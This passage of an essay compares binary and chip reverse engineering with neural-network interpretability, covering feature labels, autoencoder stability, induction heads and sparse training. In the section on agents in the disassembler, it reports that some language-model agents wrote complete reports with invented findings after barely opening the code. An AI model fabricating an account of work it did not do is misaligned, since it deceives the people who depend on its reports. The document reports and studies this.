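All four tests in the table concern the inputs that activate a unit, so a label can pass them and still be wrong about the unit's effect on the model. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2023 with the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The neuron might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and a label such as "periods" would fit either case.

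Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, wrote labels from the output side instead. Their simplest method takes a feature's direction $v_f$ and applies the matrix $W_U$, which the model uses at the end to score possible next tokens:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step. The tokens with the largest values in *w* are the ones the feature promotes most directly, and a language model summarizes them in a label. Another method amplifies the feature while the model runs and records which tokens' scores change most.

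To test how well a label described a feature's effect on the output, the researchers amplified the feature and had the model write text. They did the same with two random features, then asked a judge which of the three sets of text matched the label. For one group of features in Gemma-2-2B, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with ordinary labels and 57% with labels from the token scores, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Ordinary labels were generally better at predicting what activates a feature, and combining both kinds of evidence usually worked best on both tests.

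A feature's input and output labels can describe different parts of the same function. One feature activated on sentences about business and competition and promoted words about war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Among 100 features whose labels had passed both tests, the input and output labels were similar for 41 and had no clear connection for 13. For the rest, the two labels complemented each other or one was more general.

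Output labels can also help with features that seem never to activate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used them to write new prompts for features that Neuronpedia listed as dead, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream but only 9% of those in MLP layers. Unlike input labels, output labels aren't limited by the text researchers collected, because they come from the model's output matrix.

An automated description of what activates a neuron can leave out the neuron's effect on the output. For example, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds "John" to the output, but the description of what activates it doesn't mention John. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they chose neurons using evidence of both what activates them and how they affect the output. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected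 harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

Steering experiments show that a feature's label can fail to predict its effect on the model's output. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) amplified a feature labeled "mentions of tennis and related terms" and gave the model the prompt "My favorite sport is". The model's answer changed from baseball to soccer, and it wrote about tennis only when the strength was doubled. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) steered with a feature that looked like philosophy of mind and found no philosophical words in 45 answers on unrelated subjects. When two related features were added to the first, such words appeared in 32 of 36 answers. Adding three directions usually pushes the model harder than adding one at the same setting, so the extra strength may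 explain part of the difference. Neither result shows that the labels were wrong about what activates these features.

### Names without an original

Stripping a program removes its variable names, but researchers who keep the debugging information can check recovered names against the originals. Training never names a network's features, so researchers can only test whether a label predicts what the feature does. In one way this is a better test than matching an original name, because it concerns behavior. But several labels may predict the behavior equally well, and then nothing determines which is correct.

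Analysts can also tolerate more wrong names than readers of attribution graphs can tolerate wrong labels. If a decompiler calls a counter `price`, an analyst can see from the surrounding code that it goes up by one on each pass through a loop, and can correct the name. In an attribution graph, a reader sees a feature's label and a few connections to other labeled features. The reader can go back to the activating passages, but the label came from that same kind of evidence. A wrong label is therefore harder to notice, and it can mislead the reader about every feature connected to it.

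### Whether a network has types

A type restricts which operations make sense. A program can dereference an address, but multiplying two addresses is probably a mistake. Type inference works because programs treat addresses, whole numbers and decimals differently, and those differences remain in the instructions.

A network treats nearly all its values alike, multiplying them by weights, adding them up and passing them through the same few functions. Dimensions limit which operations can apply to a value, since a vector of 768 numbers can't be multiplied by a matrix that takes 3,072. But researchers already know the dimensions, and these are the same for every feature in the residual stream.

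Analysts learn the most about a value when the program passes it to a function they know, such as `strlen`. The closest equivalent in a neural network is the output matrix, which connects directions to words, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues could read labels from it. Earlier layers have no documented functions, and reading labels from the output matrix works less well for features there. It also fails for features that words don't express well, such as a token's position in the text.

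Multidimensional features are the hardest case. Suppose a network stores the day of the week as a point (*x*, *y*) on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and the other six days evenly spaced. The small transformer that learned clock arithmetic used sines and cosines, which place numbers on circles in much this way. To move forward one day, the network turns the point by a seventh of a circle:

$$x_{\text{new}} = 0.62x - 0.78y, \qquad y_{\text{new}} = 0.78x + 0.62y$$

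Rotating Monday's point, (1, 0), by a seventh of a circle gives (0.62, 0.78), which is Tuesday, and the same formula takes every other day to the next. Doubling Monday's point gives (2, 0), which is not a day. So the pair has something like a type, which allows rotation but not scaling. The network doesn't enforce this, so later layers will still compute with (2, 0), and their results may have little to do with days.

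A researcher who labels one direction at a time would miss that *x* and *y* form a pair. The *x* direction is strongest on Monday and weaker on Sunday and Tuesday, so its label might be "days around Monday". The *y* direction is strongest on Wednesday and might get the label "midweek". This is the same mistake as splitting `Point` into `v8` and `v9`. Both labels could score well on detection and simulation, because each predicts when its own direction is active. To find the mistake, the researcher would have to rotate *x* and *y* together by a seventh of a circle and check that the model's answer moves forward one day, whichever day it started from.

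## Annotation databases and feature dashboards

Reverse engineers save recovered names and types in a database, and each entry can make other parts of the program easier to read. Interpretability researchers now publish millions of feature labels. A label helps people who look up that feature, but it is much less useful for interpreting other features.

### What an analyst's database holds

Hex-Rays' *Igor's Tip of the Week #174* describes the files in the database that IDA creates for each binary. One file holds names, comments and function boundaries, whether IDA found them or the analyst entered them. Another holds type definitions. A third holds a copy of the program's data and is usually four or five times the size of the original file. The database also stores cross-references, which list the places that call a function or use an address. Analysts can correct IDA's mistakes in the database,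 for example by moving the start of a function that IDA put at the wrong byte.

Suppose a stripped shop program contains these three functions, in slightly tidied decompiler output:

```c
long FUN_1000(long p)
{ return *(long *)(p + 16) * *(long *)(p + 24); }

void FUN_1040(long p)
{ printf("%s: %ld cents\n", *(char **)(p + 8), FUN_1000(p)); }

bool FUN_1080(long p, long q)
{ return FUN_1000(p) > FUN_1000(q); }
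```

The message in the second function suggests that offset 8 holds an item's name and that `FUN_1000` returns an amount of money. Tripwire's *Ghidra 101* recommends log and debug messages as a source of names. The first function multiplies two numbers to get the amount, so the numbers are probably a price and a quantity.

The analyst renames `FUN_1000` to `line_total`, defines a structure called `Item` with these fields, and tells the decompiler that `line_total` takes a pointer to an `Item`. The decompiler can then infer that the callers handle items too:

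```c
long line_total(Item *p)
{ return p->price * p->quantity; }

void FUN_1040(Item *p)
{ printf("%s: %ld cents\n", p->name, line_total(p)); }

bool FUN_1080(Item *p, Item *q)
{ return line_total(p) > line_total(q); }
```

The analyst has not touched the third function, but a reader can now see that it checks whether one item costs more than another.

The analyst might have labeled the price and quantity the wrong way round, since their product is the same either way. If the analyst later finds code that adds 1 to offset 16 whenever a customer adds another of the same item, swapping the two field names corrects every function that uses them. Until then, the mistake appears in all of them. Some corrections also have side effects, and Hex-Rays' *Igor's Tip of the Week #172* warns that IDA overwrites the neighboring fields if an analyst gives a field a larger type.

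The name `line_total` looks the same whether the analyst proved it or guessed it, unless a comment gives the evidence. *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering* (Henry and Peterson, 2020) reports interviews with experienced reverse engineers, who had trouble keeping track of hypotheses and organizing results. Many also had limited ways to share files.

### Carrying annotations to a new version

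When a vendor releases an update, functions move to new addresses and the old database no longer fits. Ghidra's *Version Tracking Introduction* describes how to pair up functions and data in the two versions and copy the annotations across. Ghidra's *Version Tracking Workflow* recommends starting with the strictest comparisons:

1. Match functions whose bytes are identical and occur only once in each version.
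2. Match functions whose instructions are identical apart from their operands, which are the registers, addresses and numbers they use.
3. Match identical data, such as text strings.
4. Match functions and data that have the same name in both versions.
5. Use the accepted matches to find others.

An analyst can safely accept all the matches from the first three steps at once. Matches based on names need more care, because a short wrapper function in one version may have the same name as the real function in the other.

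The last step uses accepted matches to infer new ones. When an analyst accepts a match between two functions, Ghidra suggests that the functions they call also match. In the workflow's example, the old version calls `addPerson` where the new one calls `FUN_004011a0`, so these are probably the same function. Ghidra's *Version Tracking Program Correlators* explains another algorithm, which turns each function into a vector of the accepted matches it refers to. Rarer references get more weight, and a small angle between two vectors suggests a match.

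When a function has several identical candidate matches, Ghidra gives each pair a perfect similarity score of 1.0 but a confidence below 0.7, and the analyst has to inspect the surrounding code to choose. Binary Ninja can apply matches automatically, using similarity and confidence thresholds set by the user.

### Dashboards, graphs and the neuron atlas

A feature dashboard collects the evidence about one feature. On Neuronpedia, a dashboard shows the texts that activate the feature most strongly, the next tokens it promotes and how often it is active. Visitors can also type their own text to see whether it activates the feature. *Announcing Neuronpedia* describes this kind of testing as crucial because the strongest examples can be misleading.

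Visitors to Neuronpedia can search more than 50 million latents and other vectors. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations on its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

| Resource | What it records | Who writes or corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| IDA or Ghidra database | Names, types, comments and function boundaries in one binary | The analyst |
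| Neuronpedia dashboard | Activating texts, promoted tokens and explanations for one feature | Language models write many explanations, and users can add their own |
| Attribution graph | Active features on one prompt and their effects on each other | Software draws it, and researchers group and label the nodes |
| Goodfire's neuron atlas | Descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Goodfire's AI agents write the descriptions |

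A label may never have been checked. On Neuronpedia, one latent in the small model Pythia-70M is labeled "the action of understanding or explaining meanings". GPT-4o-mini generated the label at a bot's request, and the page shows no score for it. Visitors can have another model generate a new explanation.

In April 2026, Neuronpedia added attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include nodes for attention. These graphs list the pairs of features that contributed most to the model attending from one token to another, which the original graphs left out.

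### Whether one label helps with the next

Nodes in Neuronpedia's attribution graphs link to feature dashboards, so a better label for a feature can help readers of every graph that contains it. A better function name can likewise help readers of every function that calls it.

But a feature label is only text, and neither the autoencoder nor the graph uses it. By contrast, when the analyst gave `line_total` a type, the decompiler used that type to rewrite two other functions. If somebody improves a feature's label, a person or a language model still has to reread the evidence for the connected features.

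Researchers could test whether existing feature labels improve later ones by having a language model label a set of features twice, once with the labels of connected features and once without them. If the first set better predicted the features' activations and effects on new text, the existing labels would be helping. Repeating the test with a few deliberately wrong labels would show how far mistakes spread.

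### Labels after retraining

Version tracking works because most of a program usually stays the same between releases, and compilers tend to turn unchanged source code into similar instructions. Retraining a sparse autoencoder from a new random seed changes all of its weights, even if the model and the training text are the same. Latent 500 in one run has no connection with latent 500 in the next, so researchers have to match latents by their directions.

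*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* counts two latents as shared if they are each other's match in both the encoder and the decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Matched directions can therefore be up to about 46 degrees apart. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold but compares only decoder directions, which is an easier test to pass.

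| Model | Latents per autoencoder | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | 30% of latents shared |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% of latents shared |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75% average chance that a latent reappears |

The easier test and the smaller autoencoder probably explain part of the higher figure for GPT-2. In the Pythia experiments, agreement between runs fell with autoencoder size and rose with longer training. Even with nine runs to compare, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight.

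The 75% figure is an average over latents that vary widely in stability. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders and found that many latents reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio because unstable latents are active less often.

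Labels give some warning that a latent is unstable. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, and GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the labels alone. A high detection score does not guarantee stability. One Pythia latent, labeled as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865 on detection. Its match in another run had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. The first label may have been accurate, but the second autoencoder had no close equivalent of that latent.

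Autoencoders trained from different seeds often seem to divide the same region of activation space differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents as a group covered much the same directions in every run, although the individual latents differed. They also pooled latents from several runs and used those most likely to reappear to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary autoencoder, and labels for its latents should last longer.

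Neurons don't have this problem because they are part of the model, so the atlas's descriptions remain valid as long as the weights don't change. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, keeps each neuron in place but may change what the neuron does. Neuronpedia lists Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version as separate models, and a researcher who copies a label from one to the other should test it again.

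A neuron's number doesn't help find its counterpart in a model trained from scratch. Shuffling the neurons in an MLP layer, along with their weights, doesn't change any output, so neuron 500 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 500 in another. Gerasimov and colleagues cite methods that match features across different model designs, but the percentages in the table apply only to new seeds on the same model.

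### AI agents in the disassembler

AI agents now use the same tools as human analysts. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*, a 2026 survey, finds that they usually work on code decompiled by Ghidra or IDA Pro.

In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models two programs that 48 people had analyzed in an earlier study. One was a server whose administrator password depended on the clock, and the other was a file manager with weak encryption keys. The models had 61 tools for reading the programs in IDA but, like the people, could not run the programs. Each model made five attempts per program and wrote a report, which a grader checked for seven points of understanding.

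| Analyst | Server, average out of 7 | File manager, average out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The three best models took about 11 minutes per program, compared with 75 and 47 minutes for the top people. Doria and colleagues chose those people by points per minute, so slower analysts with equally high scores could have been left out. Both programs and their source code were public before some of the models were trained, so those models' training data may have included them.

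The best agents looked at about as many functions as the top people did but rarely returned to one. On the server, 8% of a typical agent's function views were repeats, compared with 86% for a typical person. The agents also never renamed anything or wrote a comment, although they had tools for both. They kept their findings in their context, the text a model can take into account at once, so the next analyst would get a report but no annotated database.

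This works for small programs. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real binaries and found that the share whose decompiled code would fill a million-token context ranged from 1.9% for Linux system files to 39.1% for Windows applications.

In another experiment, the agents received the original source code of each function they opened. The three best models then looked at 65% of the server's functions instead of 89%, and 33% of the file manager's instead of 73%, with almost the same scores. A strong agent can evidently read much less when the names and types are good. Source code is also cleaner than decompiled code in other ways, so a well-annotated database would save at most this much reading.

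### Agents in interpretability, and what people must check

Interpretability researchers also use agents. Goodfire reported in *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) that all its researchers and engineers used AI tools daily. For the neuron atlas, Tigges and colleagues used agents to run experiments on neurons and then describe them. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides the texts that activate a neuron into groups and has several agents write and refine an explanation for each group.

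The tests of those descriptions don't show how the agents compare with human researchers or whether an agent could explain a whole behavior. The task in the binary study was closer to explaining a whole behavior, since its seven points covered how a program worked and how someone could break into it.

A fluent report is poor evidence that an agent did the work. Doria and colleagues recorded 17 attempts that scored zero. In 12 of these, the agent made at most two useful tool calls and then wrote a complete report with invented findings. All 12 came from open-weight models, but an analyst should check any agent's log to see whether the agent opened the code it describes. The analyst can then test the important claims by running the program, for example by calculating the administrator password from the clock and trying to log in.

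The grader needs checking too. Doria and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the grader, and it agreed with human annotators on 94.5% of a sample. At that rate, it would have misgraded about 240 of the 4,410 points across all their experiments.

A researcher should confirm that a feature label belongs to the exact model and autoencoder in use, and then test the label on new text. If an argument depends on what the feature does, the researcher should also run a steering test.

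## Conventions, library code and recognizable patterns

Parts of almost any binary look familiar before anyone has studied it, because compilers follow published rules and programmers reuse a lot of code. Analysts therefore don't have to work out every entry in an annotation database themselves. Many of the beacons that experts rely on come from these rules and reused code. Nobody wrote such rules for the inside of a trained network, but some patterns recur across networks.

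### What people and compilers leave in a binary

Calling conventions exist because people compile different parts of a program at different times, and the parts have to work together. On 64-bit Linux, a caller puts the first six whole numbers or addresses in rdi, rsi, rdx, rcx, r8 and r9, in that order, and finds the result in rax. An analyst can therefore learn something about a function without opening it:

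```
mov   edi, 5
mov   esi, 80
call  0x401170
mov   [rbp-8], rax
```

Since edi and esi are the lower halves of rdi and rsi, the function at 0x401170 probably takes two inputs, here 5 and 80. It also returns a value, which the caller stores. The analyst can't be certain, because a compiler may ignore the convention for a function that no outside code can call.

Other regularities are just as useful:

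| Regularity | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Function opening | The bytes `55 48 89 e5` | A function starts here |
| System call, a request to the operating system | 59 in rax, then `syscall` | The program is about to run another program |
| Cryptographic constant | The number `d76aa478` | The program computes an MD5 hash |
| Library code | The bytes of `strlen` | The function's name and documentation |

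MD5 is a hash function that turns text of any length into a 16-byte number. Its designer fixed 64 constants derived from the sine function, the first of which is `d76aa478`. A programmer who changed any of them would get hashes that didn't match anyone else's, so the same constants appear in many programs.

### Labeling library code automatically

Some programs load their libraries when they run, so the names of library functions stay in the file. Others contain their own copy of the library code. Stripping removes the names from that copy, so `strlen` becomes an unnamed function. Hex-Rays' *IDA F.L.I.R.T. Technology* estimates that about half the functions in real programs come from libraries. With one compiler, a program that only printed "Hello, world!" contained 58 library functions and one function that the programmer had written.

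Those figures date from the days of MS-DOS, but Hex-Rays still uses the same basic method to label library functions:

1. For each library function, the tool records the first 32 bytes and masks any that vary between programs. The distance in a call instruction, for example, depends on where the called function ends up in the file.
2. It arranges these patterns in a tree, in which functions with the same opening share a branch.
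3. If two functions have the same pattern, it compares a checksum of the bytes that follow, up to the next one that varies.
4. If the checksums also match, it looks for a later byte that differs.
5. If it finds none, it checks which other functions the two call.

The functions `strupr` and `strlwr`, which convert text to upper and lower case, differ only in whether they call `toupper` or `tolower`. If the tool fails to recognize `tolower`, it may not be able to name `strlwr` either.

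Hex-Rays considers a wrong name worse than a missing one, so its tool ignores very short functions unless they refer to something it can name. Some longer functions, such as `remove` and `unlink` in one library, are impossible to tell apart, but this does little harm because they have the same implementation and either name describes it.

A signature works only if the library's source and the compiler are close to the ones the toolmaker used. Analysts can also make their own signatures. Google Cloud describes reverse engineering contestants who did this for a stripped Linux program that mixed library code with the code they needed to read. NSFOCUS's *Function Identification in Reverse Engineering of IoT Devices* favors library signatures over the findcrypt plug-in for identifying the encryption a program uses. Chip analysts similarly use templates to identify gates.

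### A neural network that somebody designed

Jane Street, a trading firm, published a neural network with all its weights and asked readers to work out what it did. The network takes a short text as input and outputs 0 for almost every text. The firm's 2026 account describes how a university student named Alex solved the puzzle.

Alex began with the last layers and saw at once that all the weights were whole numbers. Training produces weights such as 0.0173, so somebody must have built this network by hand. The second-to-last layer had 48 neurons in three groups of 16, with the same weights in each group and biases that differed by 1. Alex worked out that the two layers compare 16 bytes with 16 stored ones. For a byte *v* and a stored value *t*, they compute

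$$h(v) = \text{ReLU}(v-t-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(v-t) + \text{ReLU}(v-t+1)$$

If *t* is 100, this gives:

| *v* | ReLU(*v* − 101) | ReLU(*v* − 100) | ReLU(*v* − 99) | *h*(*v*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 102 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The final neuron adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it is positive only if every byte matches. Alex could read the 16 stored values from the biases, but he didn't know how the rest of the network turned a text into the bytes it compared with those values.

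After hours of looking for readable parts, he tried to make a computer work backward from the answer. He turned every neuron into an equation, with an extra variable to record whether its ReLU had cut the value to zero, and gave the equations to a constraint solver. The solver ran without finishing, so he simplified the network:

- A neuron with only one input, of weight 1, just passes a value along, so he merged it with its source.
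- If all of a neuron's incoming weights are positive, its ReLU never has a negative number to remove, so he connected its inputs directly to the next layer.
- Two neurons with exactly the same inputs always have the same value, so he merged them.

These and similar steps cut about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. Alex then calculated the range of values each neuron could take, much as value-set analysis does for registers, and found that many neurons could only be 0 or 1. This let him switch to a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions. After a day, the SAT solver had reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000 but got no further.

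He made progress again by reasoning that the designer of a good puzzle would need a function that nobody could reverse by search. Hash functions are the standard example. When he plotted the layer widths, he saw a pattern of length 48 that repeated exactly 32 times. He asked ChatGPT which common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation and learned that nearly all of them do. So he fed texts to the network, computed several kinds of hash for the same texts, and found that only MD5 matched the values in the second-to-last layer.

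The match failed for texts longer than 32 characters. To find out why, Alex ran an ordinary MD5 program, recorded the values of each variable, and searched the network's 32 blocks for neurons with the same values. He traced the fault to the first seven layers, which store the text's length in bits. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits, which MD5 writes as the bytes 128, 1, 0, 0, because 384 is 128 + 1 × 256. The network stored 384, 0, 0, 0 instead. Alex spent two days on this and hoped it would help him solve the puzzle, but Jane Street told him the bug was an accident.

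The biases already contained the target hash, so he only needed to find a text that produced it. Hints in the puzzle suggested two lowercase English words. An earlier attempt with the 10,000 most common words had failed, but a longer list worked. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), another solver's account, reports that the answer was "bitter lesson", the title of an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. He argues that general methods with more computing power beat methods built on human knowledge.

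According to the same account, the solver never needed the 2,719 layers before the last two. That is true only for someone who already knows that those layers compute MD5, which took Alex days to discover.

Software methods worked on this network because a person had designed it. Whole-number weights made it safe to merge neurons exactly. The repeated blocks came from an algorithm that repeats its steps, and Alex could compare the neurons with a published MD5 program. In an ordinary trained network, hardly any weight is exactly 1 and two neurons almost never have identical inputs, so his merging rules would remove almost nothing.

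### Regularities that come from the architecture

People design a trained network's architecture, so researchers know part of its structure in advance. For example, the residual stream resembles a calling convention because all the layers use it to pass information on. But a calling convention also specifies which register holds which input, whereas each model can use different directions in the stream for the same information.

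Olah suggests that the activation function encourages features to line up with neurons. This makes sense because ReLU works on each neuron separately, so it treats the neurons' axes differently from other directions. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis.

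### Induction heads

The best-known pattern that training produces by itself is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. In the earlier example of a text about Aunt Sally, such a head makes "Sally" more likely after the second "Aunt". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers do this:

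1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the token after it. The position of "Sally" now also carries the information that "Aunt" came before.
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head attends to positions that carry this information, and finds "Sally".
3. It copies "Sally" to the output.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in the training data. Researchers therefore test for it with *n* random tokens repeated once, where *n* is usually 50. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head gives to the right place:

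$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha(i,\; i-n+1)$$

Here α(*i*, *j*) is the attention from position *i* to position *j*. In the sequence A B C D A B C D, the second B is at position 6, so the head should attend to position 3, where C followed the first B. Library signatures match bytes, but the weights of induction heads differ from model to model, so this test matches behavior instead. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports a simple structure in the weights, though its theory depends on a modified transformer and a minimal task.

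Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers and saw induction heads form early in training in models of every size, as long as they had more than one layer. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) found them in a model with 66 billion parameters. It is even possible to predict when they will appear. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted this formula for the number of training tokens:

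$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

*B* is the number of texts per training step and *C* is the length of each text in tokens. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, but repetition in the training text did matter. Models trained on pieces of 16 tokens or fewer, which rarely contain the same pair of words twice, never formed induction heads. So induction heads recur because different models learn from similar text, unlike calling conventions, which recur because people agreed on them.

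Recognizing an induction head doesn't show everything it does. Olsson and colleagues suggested that these heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to improve its predictions by using earlier parts of a text. Their evidence was causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) separates induction heads from function vector heads, which represent the task that a series of examples demonstrates. Aoyama and colleagues describe function vector heads as the ones that learn tasks from a few examples.

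### How often patterns recur

Induction heads could be an exception, so researchers have also trained the same model several times from different random starting values and checked which parts reappear. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared the activations of every pair of neurons across five such models. Only 1–5% of neurons had a counterpart that consistently activated on the same inputs. Those neurons usually had a clear interpretation and fell into a few families.

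Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five models through training. They scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model, minus its highest correlation after they randomly mixed that model's neurons. Late in training, about 5.7% of neurons scored high enough to count as universal. This share rose to 11.3% with a looser threshold and fell to 2.4% with a stricter one.

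Nandan and colleagues also report that removing these few neurons disrupted the models' predictions far more than removing all the others. Much of the disruption came from removing shared neurons in the first layer. If the finding holds up, researchers could learn a lot by studying the few neurons the models share. But it would also mean that about 94% of the neurons hardly matter, which is surprising enough to need confirmation.

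When a model is retrained, attention heads recur more in some layers than in others. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, used attention weights on 100 prompts to match each head with the most similar head in the same layer of a retrained model. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have some similarity, and 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads reappeared.

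In the deeper models, the middle layers were least alike, and the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues found that heads matched better across models trained with AdamW, a common training method that keeps weights small, and that these models predicted text about as well as those trained without it. The training method, which developers choose for other reasons, can therefore affect how likely a circuit found in one model is to exist in another.

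### Training networks to be readable

Developers could also impose conventions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left. Each neuron in such a model has few connections, so a concept can't easily spread over many places.

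They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, freezing everything else at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and it has just 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron activates on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
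2. A later attention head uses the neuron that detects any mark to find where the string began.
3. The head copies the value of the other neuron to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

Another circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so two brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long nested list would make the model close only one bracket, and it did. Such lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that they use a related method.

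Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to train a leading model this way. Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the need for special training is a drawback, but he accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean. As a partial remedy, his team has tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations. In early tests, changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model also changed the ordinary model's answer.

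*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on English stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the search could also find circuits for tasks the model doesn't perform. A circuit of about 30 nodes could predict "is" after a sentence about a boy and "when" after one about a girl with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Some nodes also had a different function in the extracted circuit than in the full model. Drori attributes these problems to the search method, not to sparse training itself.

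In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided that search by testing one weight at a time. They removed a weight, noted where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule counted only if it also worked on new text. They found such rules for 15% of the nonzero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in one of Drori's, compared with 1.5% in Drori's ordinary model. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still lack a simple description.

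Restricting activations instead of weights may have smaller drawbacks. Korznikov and colleagues limited a small story model to at most eight active neurons per layer for each token, then tested whether a description of a neuron could be used to predict when it activates. Accuracy was 87%, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. The restricted model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the ordinary model's text prediction. Nobody knows whether this would work for a model that has to do more than tell children's stories.

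### Krueger's distinction

The AI researcher David Krueger discussed this choice in general terms in 2022, in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering (follow-up to “cars and elephants”)*. Deep learning produces capable systems that people don't understand, and reverse engineering tries to add the understanding. Engineers could instead start with systems they understand and try to make them more capable. Krueger calls such systems "well-founded AI", following the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He thinks competition favors reverse engineering, safety favors the second approach, and researchers can pursue both. Sparse training is between the two, because developers choose the form of the network but still have to discover what it learned.

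One possible argument for reverse engineering is that recognizing a good explanation may be easier than designing a system from scratch. Krueger notes that this assumes people can reliably recognize one, and Drori's nonsense circuit is a reason to doubt that they can. A commenter countered that engineers would still need to reverse engineer systems they had designed, since even a well-documented program can behave in ways nobody intended. The bug in Jane Street's network supports this, because the network's designers had chosen every step but learned about the bug from a student who had reverse engineered it.

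Krueger agreed that any system needs testing, but said the main obstacle is whether people can understand a full explanation of something so complex. He saw no reason why understanding it would be easier for someone who starts from a finished network than for someone who builds one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar worry about their own approach, that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

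## Reverse engineering chips from their gates

A chip analyst reads a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and the wires between them. People design chips, as they do software, but a netlist looks more like a trained network than a binary does. Each logic gate computes one simple function, such as AND or XOR, of inputs that are each 0 or 1. The netlist also includes flip-flops, memory cells that each hold one bit and can change only when the chip's clock ticks.

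A binary can be read in order, because the processor runs one instruction after another. A netlist is a fixed graph with no instructions, and its gates all work at the same time, much as the neurons in a layer do. *DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering* (Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) notes that netlists lack module boundaries, a module hierarchy, and meaningful labels. A neural network's files also lack these below the level of layers and attention heads.

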